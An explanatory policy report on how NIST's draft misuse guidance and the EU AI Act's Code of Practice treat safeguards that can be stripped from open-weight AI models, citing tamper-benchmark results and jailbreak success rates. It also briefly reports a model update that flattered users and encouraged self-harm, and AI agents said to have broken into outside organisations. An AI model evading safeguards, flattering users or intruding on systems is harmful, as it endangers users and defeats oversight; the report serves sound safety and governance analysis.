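# How government guidance and regulation treat removable safeguards in AI risk assessment

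## What a removable safeguard is, and four ways an assessment can treat it

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a person break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and add safeguards meant to keep the models from giving that help. Many of these safeguards are removable, which means that anyone who has a copy of the model's weights can switch them off or train them away. Governments in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have written guidance, codes and laws on managing the risks from these models. Whoever writes a rule on risk assessment has to choose whether developers must assess the model with its safeguards on or the model an attacker could turn it into.

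A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through a service, such as a chat app. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels of access. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three levels are chat apps, interfaces for other companies' software, and services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without receiving it. Users can download the weights from the fifth level up, and the top two levels add the training code and data. Most published models stop at the fifth level, so the common label "open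 source" does not really fit them.

Publishing a model's weights has large benefits. Groups that could never afford to train the model themselves can adapt it to a minority language or to medical notes, outside researchers can examine it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But publication also removes most of the developer's means of stopping misuse.

### Which safeguards survive when somebody else holds the weights

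A developer can try to prevent misuse at several points. The earliest is when choosing the training data. If the developer filters out technical papers on dangerous viruses, the model never learns much about them. Refusal training comes later, when the model already has the knowledge, and teaches it to decline harmful requests. Once the model is finished, the developer can add input and output filters, which are separate programs that check each request and answer and block dangerous ones. The developer can also monitor accounts by watching for patterns of misuse, checking who customers are and banning offenders.

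Account monitoring stops as soon as the model runs on someone else's computer, because there is no account to monitor. Filters are almost as easy to remove. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, and *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts that as useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. But the filter is a separate program, so a user can choose not to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls disabling such tools "trivial".

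Refusal training is a harder case because it is part of the weights and so comes with the download. Someone who only chats with the downloaded model will meet the refusals that the developer trained into it. But anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes refusal training as often easy to reverse this way. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist retraining, and their papers often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of rounds of hostile training. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best result was several hundred rounds.

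Filtering the training data is the hardest safeguard to undo because the model lacks the filtered knowledge, rather than having it suppressed. AISI ranks filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. It still offers only partial protection, since an attacker can restore some of the knowledge through further training or by giving the model a textbook.

The developer also cannot take back a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back in this way. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which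 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies on private disks remain. A developer can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

### How practical removal is

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removal works on a wide range of models and whether it leaves them fit for use, neither of which follows from the above. It tried nine types of tampering on each of 21 open-weight language models. Tampering here means changing a model's weights or its internal representations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Six types trained the model further on harmful material, and one interfered with its internal representations. The other two trained it only on harmless data, to imitate a business that adapts a model in good faith and damages its safeguards by accident.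 For each pairing of model and attack, the team searched for the most damaging settings over 40 trials, reasonably assuming that a real attacker would not give up after one attempt.

After tampering, the team put harmful requests to the model and graded each answer from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They also gave it 560 questions from a general exam of knowledge and reasoning. They counted tampering as successful only if harmful compliance rose while the model kept most of its abilities. For the main results, they allowed the exam score to fall by at most 10% of its original value. Without that limit the results would be misleading, because a badly damaged model may comply with every harmful request and still be of little use to a criminal. When the search targeted harmful answers alone, the exam score of one model with 8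 billion parameters (another word for weights, and the usual measure of a model's size) fell from 59% to 18%.

With the limit in place, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had no special hardening. The six types of harmful training had similar scores when averaged over the models, ranging from 0.76 to 0.84. Even the harmless training raised scores. Some of the models had weak safeguards to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.

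Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against attacks on its safeguards, and most of them did about as badly as the original. The main exception lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on the exam, compared with 0.45 for the unhardened model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models themselves. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Against a deliberately weak attack, with little harmful data and few training steps, one defence cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it had almost no effect against a strong attack. A claim that a safeguard is robust therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

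It is less clear how far this applies to the models that worry governments. The largest of the 21 models in the study had 8 billion parameters, while the biggest open-weight models now have trillions, so the word "leading" in the University of Waterloo's press statement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, overstates their standing. Preliminary runs on one model of 32 billion parameters and one of 70 billion gave scores from 0.86 to 0.93, so extra size did not protect models in that range. The evidence for the largest models is thinner. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated removal on Kimi K2, a Chinese model of about a trillion parameters. It also reports a test of 27 models in which two with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. The article adds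 that removing safeguards from the largest models is uncertain and can degrade them, and that it was not publicly known whether the newest releases would resist removal.

TamperBench is also limited because its main score measures how willing a model is to help and how convincing the help looks, but not whether the help would work, which a risk assessment also has to establish.

### Four treatments, and one invented model

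Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to publish its weights. In this invented example, the model completes 4 of 100 dangerous test tasks as shipped and 62 with its safeguards off. The developer's danger line is 50, above which it considers a model too dangerous to release without effective protection. The best model already available for download completes 55 with its safeguards off. An assessor can treat the new model's safeguards in four ways.

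| Treatment | What it settles | Result for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| As-shipped test | What the model does with its safeguards in place, as ordinary users meet it | 4 of 100 |
| Safeguards-off capability test | What the model can do when its safeguards are absent or removed | 62 of 100 |
| Safeguard robustness test | How well the safeguards hold against someone trying to defeat or remove them | How much effort it takes to get from 4 to 62 |
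| Removal assumption | Which safeguards the final risk judgement may count | None that the expected attacker could remove, so the developer must compare 62 with its line of 50 |

Real assessments contain examples of each test. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published results on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For part of that work, CAISI tested the model as shipped and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models used for comparison.

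OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports a safeguards-off capability test of gpt-oss. The company retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The retrained version did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" capability level for biological risk. Besides removing refusals, the test involved elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do. A tester who only removes refusals may well report a lower figure. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published results from hostile retraining before release.

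TamperBench consists mostly of safeguard robustness tests. So does *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Robustness tests vary widely in what they allow the attacker to do. If the testers may only type prompts, a good result shows nothing about what happens when someone retrains the model.

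Not every real model has a gap as wide as the one between 4 and 62. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused, but the testers got round this by repeating the request a few times. An as-shipped test of such a model comes close to measuring its full danger. The choice of treatment matters most for a model with good refusals, because its as-shipped score is reassuring but is the poorest guide to what someone holding the weights could do.

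The removal assumption is a rule for the last step of an assessment, where the assessor turns scores into a decision, so a developer can run every test in the table without adopting it. The developer of the invented model could do this in good faith. It reports the 4 and the 62, and hires a team that tries and fails to break the safeguards through the chat interface. It then writes that the model's underlying capability is above the line, that robust safeguards bring it down to 4, and that the residual risk (the risk that remains after counting safeguards) is acceptable. It publishes the weights, and the first person to retrain the model to remove the safeguards has a model that scores 62.

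Testing against retraining as well would not close the gap by itself, because safeguards need to be removed only once. Stripped models circulate on the same public sites as the originals, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that somebody has retrained specifically to disable safeguards. The developer might find that removal takes a skilled person several days and argue that this deters nearly everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but the average user's skill is the wrong thing to measure when users can download a model that someone else has already stripped.

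The removal assumption depends more on a safeguards-off capability test than the reverse. An assessor who is not allowed to count removable safeguards cannot use the as-shipped score of 4, and without a safeguards-off test the assessment has no main number.

The assessment also depends heavily on who the "expected attacker" is. If the developer keeps the invented model closed, a customer with an account cannot switch off the filters, so an assessor who applies the removal assumption can still give credit for them unless the weights are stolen. Filtered training data needs no separate credit in either case, because its effect is already in the safeguards-off score, which might have been 30 instead of 62 if the developer had filtered well.

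Legislation can also require an assessment to go beyond the as-shipped model, but only to a limited extent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bars providers from marketing AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless adequate safeguards are in place. Its recital 12, an explanatory passage, lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible measures. In judging whether they are adequate, a provider must consider foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". On a natural reading, that covers a user who gets past a system's refusals through prompting but not one who retrains it, so the recital does not make a removal assumption, at least for these images.

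### How binding a document can be

Draft guidance is not binding. An agency publishes it for comment and may change the wording, and a developer may ignore even the final version unless a law or contract refers to it. A voluntary code has more force because a company that signs it makes a public promise that others can hold it to. Technical standards are also usually voluntary, but buyers and regulators often insist on them. A statute imposes duties whether or not the company agrees, normally with penalties.

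The EU's AI Act sets up arrangements in between. Under Article 55(2), which myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models may rely on a code of practice to "demonstrate compliance" with their legal duties until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard earns a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator starts from the position that the company has met the duties the standard covers. A company that signs the code gets no such presumption, only a recognised way of making its case. A company that uses neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

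A code with this role is still optional. The AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI) may invite companies to join under *Article 56* of the Act, as amended in July 2026. The Commission must assess whether the code covers the legal duties and publish its assessment. If the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission may issue its own binding common rules.

How binding a text is doesn't determine how much it demands. Draft guidance can contain a complete removal assumption, but the invented model's developer is free to ignore it and publish based on the 4. A statute with heavy fines may require only that the developer assess its risks and describe its safeguards, in which case the 4 may well be enough.

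## NIST's draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models

The US government's guidance on assessing misuse comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Its AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, both numbered NIST AI 800-1. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers large general-purpose models that have both peaceful and dangerous uses, and is mainly for the companies that first develop them.

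The draft has seven objectives, from anticipating misuse to disclosing how the developer managed it. Each objective has practices, and each practice has recommendations and a list of records that the developer could keep as evidence. The guidance is voluntary, and developers can meet an objective in another way if a practice does not suit them. NIST's wording still shows how strongly it favours each step, since some recommendations begin with a direct instruction such as "evaluate" or "establish" and others only with "consider".

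### Which models the guidance covers

The draft guidance covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many fields, and either perform well or "could be easily modified" to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to public safety or security. The definition comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. NIST notes in the glossary that a model meets the definition even if users receive it with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses.

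A developer therefore cannot take a model out of scope by teaching it to refuse. To know whether the guidance applies, somebody has to estimate what the model could do without its refusals. The definition only determines scope, so once a model is in scope, the developer may still count the same safeguards when judging the risk.

The boundary is also vague, since NIST doesn't say what score counts as a high level of performance or how to test whether a modification is easy. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the 2024 draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimated that developers had released at least 180 models of the required size. They thought that few of these, if any, presented serious risks. The size rule excludes smaller models, including all 21 in the main TamperBench experiments.

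### Choosing the expected attacker

The assessment starts before training, when the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. The developer then writes a threat profile for each serious kind of misuse, describing who the attacker is, which chain of tasks leads to the harm, and where in the chain the model would help. The developer uses these profiles to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, counting only the risk that the model adds beyond what existing tools already pose. The developer also plans which safeguards each expected ability will need and records why they should be adequate.

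In an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST suggests three types of attacker other than governments: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can rate each attacker's ability to use AI models, including the ability to steal weights, fine-tune a model on private data and get round safeguards.

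These ratings can mislead when the weights are public, because an attacker who rates poorly can still download a copy with the safeguards already removed. NIST comes close to addressing this problem when it recommends that developers "consider" information that may become public about how to circumvent the safeguards. That covers published methods, but a developer could follow the recommendation without considering modified copies, which are easier to use than a method.

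### Measuring what the model can do

Practice 4.1 covers capability tests. It says developers should "maximize model performance" on the test tasks by adjusting prompts, adding scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), fine-tuning the model, or other means. If a real attacker could put more effort or resources into improving performance than the testers did, the developer should account for the gap when interpreting the results. The draft does not use the word "consider" in either recommendation.

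This comes close to a safeguards-off capability test, although the practice does not mention refusals. A model gets no credit for a test question it refuses, so a tester trying to maximise the score has to remove the refusals, and fine-tuning is an effective way to do that. But NIST joins the methods with "or", so a developer could improve the prompts, leave the refusal training alone, and say with some justification that it had followed the advice. It would then have to allow for attackers with the weights being able to fine-tune the model, which its own testers did not do. NIST gives no method for estimating how large that allowance should be.

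The draft also recommends that developers test during training, after training, and when the model is part of a finished product. A test during training may well happen before the model has learned to refuse requests, which would show how it behaves without safeguards, with no need to remove them.

NIST suggests that developers save money by starting with cheap automated tests, which may indicate that a model lacks dangerous abilities, and moving on to more expensive and precise tests if the results are inconclusive or worrying. If refusals are switched on during the first tests, the developer could miss dangerous abilities. The invented model scores 4 out of 100 as shipped, which looks like a lack of ability, so the developer might never run the more precise tests.

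An appendix on measurement lets testers replace tasks that are too dangerous to try with safe ones that need the same skills. They might measure whether a model can help a person make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a weapon's. A model that refuses questions about weapons may answer the harmless version in full, in which case its score reflects what it can do even with the safeguards on. This works only if the model doesn't recognise the resemblance, so testers would still need to check the answers for refusals.

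### Attacking the safeguards

Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming, in which a team tries to misuse the model despite its safeguards. NIST says the developer should choose team members for their ability to succeed, compare their time, expertise and resources with those of a relevant attacker, and give them at least as much information as an attacker would have.

NIST is more tentative about which version of the model the red team should attack. Developers should "consider" each level of access that an attacker might have, from limited use through an API (an interface for other companies' software) to direct access to the code and parameters. They should then determine the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. NIST separately recommends that developers "consider" testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. This is the only place in the main practices where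 NIST names a test without safeguards, and the wording makes that test optional even for developers who choose to follow the voluntary guidance.

Another recommendation, which does not contain the word "consider", better supports testing against retraining. Under it, the developer should evaluate whether a red team can misuse the model "in a realistic deployment context". If the developer plans to publish the weights, the realistic context is a stranger's computer with fine-tuning software. A red team that can only use the company's own chat app is testing a different deployment. This interpretation is reasonable but not certain, and NIST could have clarified it in a sentence.

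### Turning the results into a release decision

Under Practice 5.1, a developer should establish evidence that safeguards work before relying on them. NIST gives two examples of sources the developer could use, red-teaming and observing how well the safeguards of similar deployed models hold up. For open-weight models, the second source mostly shows safeguards failing. To rely on refusal training, a developer following this advice would have to explain why its own should survive when the refusal training in other published models did not.

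Practice 5.1 is the closest the draft comes to assuming that safeguards will be removed, but it excludes a safeguard only if the developer lacks evidence that it works. NIST does not specify in that practice what the safeguard has to work against, so a developer could present a successful defence against typed prompts as enough evidence.

Under Practice 5.2, the developer then judges the residual risk "in the context of implemented safeguards". Taken alone, this wording suggests that the developer can count the safeguards rather than assume they will be removed. The developer should also identify planned deployments that could change the risk, for example by changing how many people have access to the model and how much access they have. It would follow easily that publishing a model cancels some of its safeguards, but NIST leaves the developer to draw that conclusion.

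Under Practice 5.3, a developer that cannot manage the risk adequately should decide whether to modify or delay the deployment. It could add safeguards, spend longer estimating the risk or choose a more limited release. NIST also suggests considering a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world. The margin could allow for attackers who learn after release how to circumvent the safeguards, and it should be larger for more severe or less certain risks.

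A margin is a sensible way to deal with safeguards that weaken gradually, for example as people share new prompts that get past them, but it works poorly when safeguards are removed. Removal takes the invented model from 4 to 62 in one step, and no ordinary margin added to 4 would cover that.

Appendix B, a list of example mitigations, has the most direct advice on publishing weights. Developers can consider offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before making the weights available. They should also "consider the fact" that wide release severely limits any later attempt to roll the model back or stop people from sharing and modifying it. A trial on an API would show how customers try to misuse the model, but much less about what happens after retraining, unless the API also allowed fine-tuning.

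The same appendix shows that NIST knew safeguards could be removed, since it includes training methods that make it harder for later fine-tuning to strip them out. For models with public weights, NIST suggests keeping a channel for reports of misuse and working with hosting sites to deal with versions that people distribute for harmful purposes.

| Treatment | NIST's wording in the 2025 draft | How firmly NIST recommends it |
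|---|---|---|
| As-shipped test | "Evaluate" the model when it is part of a product; "consider" testing it with safeguards | Recommended in part |
| Safeguards-off capability test | "Maximize" performance, with fine-tuning as one method; "consider" testing without safeguards | Recommended by implication, but optional where named |
| Safeguard robustness test | "Evaluate" whether a red team can misuse the model; "consider" each level of access | Recommended, with attacks on the weights left for consideration |
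| Removal assumption | None | Absent |

### Refusals and open weights in the specialist appendices

Two appendices apply the guidance to particular dangers. In the one on cyberattacks, NIST gives detailed advice on elicitation. Testers can give the model the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, and test prompts and scaffolding on a separate set of practice tasks. They can read transcripts to see why the model failed, and estimate how much its performance might improve after release as outsiders find better ways to use it. NIST again includes fine-tuning among the methods but does not mention removing refusals, even though a transcript would show a refusal as clearly as any other failure.

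The appendix later lists refusals as a way to reduce risk. NIST doubts how much they can do, because harmful and harmless requests look alike in this field. Someone who wants a phishing email can ask for help with an outreach email, and someone looking for a weakness to exploit can pose as the developer who wants to fix it. Blocking every such request would also block legitimate work, so developers may need to combine refusals with other protections.

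Those other protections mostly need a hosted model. NIST recommends user accounts and monitoring for models "offered through an API", and its advice on evaluating and mitigating cyber misuse does not discuss open weights. However they release a model, developers can watch forums, news reports and security advisories for signs of misuse, but this helps mainly with the next model. They can also give a highly capable model to verified defenders first. This is one of the few measures that would still help after a model's weights are published, because the weaknesses defenders have already fixed would remain fixed. NIST warns that organisations are slow to install patches and that many old systems can no longer receive them.

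The appendix on chemical and biological misuse has a similar omission. NIST notes there that one limit of filtering the training data is that a malicious actor who steals the weights can fine-tune the model on the removed material. The appendix doesn't mention that anyone who downloads published weights can do the same.

### What changed for open models between the drafts

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) included a more specific version of the capability test, recommending that developers assess what an attacker could achieve "given access to the weights" and the ability to combine the model with other tools. This applied to every model in scope, whether or not the developer meant to publish it. The 2025 draft replaced the phrase with the advice to maximise performance.

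The 2025 wording is better in one respect because it mentions fine-tuning, while the older text referred only to testing systems "reasonably optimized" for the task. The suggestion to test a model without safeguards is also new. But the capability test no longer includes an attacker who holds the weights, and Practice 4.2 mentions that access only as one of several levels to consider.

The 2025 draft is less strict about release decisions than the 2024 draft. The 2024 objective was to widen access to a model, including by releasing its weights, only when the developer had adequately managed the misuse risk. The 2025 objective is to base deployment decisions on the available safeguards and how well they work. The later draft no longer lists cancelling a deployment as an option alongside modifying or delaying it. The 2024 draft also recommended that developers define a threshold of unacceptable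 risk for each threat profile, but the 2025 draft has no separate practice on setting thresholds. It also refers simply to evidence for safeguards, where the earlier draft recommended "reliable" evidence.

The 2024 draft was also more explicit about published weights. It asked developers to identify how much access a malicious actor would gain from each proposed deployment, and warned that sharing the weights can significantly limit options for monitoring and responding to misuse. In 2025 NIST moved most of this into the list of examples in Appendix B. The advice there to try an API first is more practical than the earlier advice to consider when publication is appropriate.

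*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the second draft, says these changes were meant to make the guidelines useful to developers of open models and proportionate in how they apply to them. It also stresses NIST's support for both open and closed development. More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

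Schuett and colleagues at GovAI had also asked for open models to be treated differently, but in some ways more strictly. They acknowledged that open models have large benefits, including outside scrutiny and less concentrated control, but they identified three problems: people can remove the safety measures, the developer cannot reverse the release, and nobody can deny access to particular users such as terrorists. They proposed that developers consider alternatives to publication and carry out more extensive risk assessments before publishing a highly capable model. They also proposed that developers not publish a model that is more capable than all existing ones.

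NIST did not put these rules for open models into the second draft. Even if it had, the guidance would not have amounted to assuming that safeguards will be removed. Schuett and colleagues also wanted developers to set capability thresholds, and to deploy a model only if it lacked the dangerous capabilities or had adequate mitigations. They cite removal as a reason for concern but do not settle whether a removable mitigation can be adequate for a published model, so that would still have had to be decided.

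### The status of the draft in late 2026

NIST released the second draft on January 15, 2025. Five days later President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed the Commerce Department to produce guidelines of this kind. When NIST updated its announcement on February 4, it was still inviting comments until March 15. The draft cites the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation did not affect, and gives the order's definition of a dual-use model in full, so the text still makes sense without the order.

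The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) web page, last updated in January 2025, lists the document as a "Second Public Draft". NIST does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn it since. A developer can use it as a statement of what NIST's specialists considered good practice in January 2025, but not as settled government policy.

CAISI has since turned to the narrower subject of how to run tests well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on another draft, NIST AI 800-2, which aims to make automated tests of language models valid, transparent and reproducible. Refusals affect all automated tests of dangerous knowledge, because an evaluator who marks a refusal as a wrong answer will underestimate the knowledge of a well-guarded model. But a rule for scoring refusals would not settle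 whether the final risk judgement may take them into account.

International guidance does not provide a rule either. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 for help with testing AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out long tasks. The scope of NAAIMES (2026) excludes both safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusals, and the interpretation of results.

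### What the draft would make of the invented model

Suppose the invented model is large enough to fall within the draft's scope. Its score of 4 as shipped does not exempt it, because somebody could easily modify it to score 62. The outcome then depends on how its developer interprets the draft.

A cautious developer fine-tunes the model for the capability test and gets 62. It takes "a realistic deployment context" to mean its planned deployment, so it gives the weights to the red team, which soon removes the refusals. The developer now has no evidence that the refusals will work after publication and cannot rely on them under Practice 5.1. The residual risk is close to that of a model scoring 62, which is above the company's limit of 50. The developer delays publication and offers the model through an API, where its filters and account monitoring still work. It might also argue that 62 is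 not far above the 55 of the best model already available, since NIST counts only added risk.

A less cautious developer also reports the 62, but counts a red team's failure in the chat app as evidence that the safeguards work, and publishes the weights based on the 4. It thought about giving the red team the weights and decided against it, which is enough because the draft only requires developers to "consider" this. A critic could object that a chat app is not the realistic context for an open-weight model, but nothing in the draft forbids the developer from counting the refusals.

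In the draft, NIST suggests recording how much access the red team had and, separately, how much access each deployment gives users. Anyone who compared the two records could see, for example, that the red team had used a chat app when the developer was about to release the model's weights to the public. But the developer decides whether anyone outside the company sees the records.

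## The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Unlike NIST's draft, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding on companies that offer advanced models in the EU. Article 55(1) sets out the main duties for providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four of them (CSET, 2025): to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure.

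A duty to assess and mitigate risk leaves open which version of the model to assess and which mitigations to count. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, fills in most of this detail. Its Safety and Security chapter comes much closer than NIST's draft to an assumption that safeguards will be removed, though it never quite states one.

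### Which models have these duties

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would therefore be very close to the threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters, the largest size in the main TamperBench experiments, would use less than a tenth as much compute on the same data.

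The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. For example, when a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the larger model's compute does not count. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

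A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so should not be classed as posing systemic risk. But the Commission does not accept that existing or planned safeguards remove that risk. As under NIST's scope rule, the provider can still cite the same safeguards later, when it must show that it has dealt with the risk.

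Developers of models with systemic risk must comply with Article 55 even if they publish the weights. The Act's open-source exemption only removes the duties to prepare technical documentation, to give information to companies that build on the model, and, for foreign providers, to appoint an EU representative. Developers must still meet the duties on copyright and on summarising the training data, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

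A smaller model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without payment. The Commission allows licences to include proportionate terms against dangerous uses. But it defines modification as a right to alter the model without restrictions, so a model whose licence forbids retraining it to remove refusals might well lose the exemption.

### What signing the Code changes, and who has signed

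Companies that sign the Code get simpler supervision. The Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. Following the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, although CSET wrote in 2025 that it would.

The Commission suggests that providers that do not sign the Code analyze how their own measures fall short of it, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. In practice, the Code is therefore also a benchmark for companies that refused to sign it.

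The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list probably overstates support for that chapter, because the Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as optional for providers that have no model with systemic risk and don't plan one.

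Several of the best-known developers of open-weight models are not on the list of signatories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi K2) and Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign. These companies have not promised to carry out the Code's particular tests, but if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, they have the same duties under Article 55 as any other provider, wherever they are based. Uploading the weights to a public download site counts as placing a model on the market.

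### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

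The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people, but the powers over general-purpose models still took effect on the original date. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules moved to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

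The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. She did not list removable safeguards as a topic, although a question about external evaluation could easily lead to them.

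*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts a company's internal testing outside the AI Office's authority. That dispute matters less for open-weight models, since a company that has published a model's weights can hardly claim that the model is still only in internal testing.

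The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit. With so few testers of its own, the office will depend heavily on what providers report about their own tests.

### Which versions a signatory has to test

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* web page reproduces the whole chapter. Under it, a signatory first writes a framework for managing risk. Before placing a model on the market, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and reports to the AI Office. It must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, humans losing control of the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

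Under the glossary's definition of "model", testing only the as-shipped version is not enough. In risk assessment, the term generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with "limited or no" mitigations, and versions in wide use. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so the unprotected version is more than an optional example. However, the definition joins the three kinds of version with "and/or", which gives a company some room to argue that a particular risk does not involve all of them.

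It is less certain that "version" covers a copy of the model if someone other than the provider removed its safeguards. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its first large training run as work on the same model, but has separate rules for changes by other people. This uncertainty should make little difference in practice, because a version that the provider makes without safeguards would show much the same abilities as that copy.

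To identify risks, signatories consider the possible sources listed in Appendix 1.3.3, which include "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", the release strategy, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. A company that plans to publish a model's weights would find it hard to justify leaving safeguard removal out of its risk scenarios. But the appendix only helps companies identify risks, and does not assign them any weight in the final decision.

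Appendix 3.2 requires testers to elicit the model's capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art and that match what the misuse actors in the risk scenario could do. It names fine-tuning as one of these methods. Under NIST's draft, a tester could improve the prompts and leave the refusals in place, but a signatory that did this would have to explain how its testing matched an attacker who can retrain the model. Appendix 3.4, which mainly concerns resources for testers, also treats refusals as a possible cause of artificially low capability scores.

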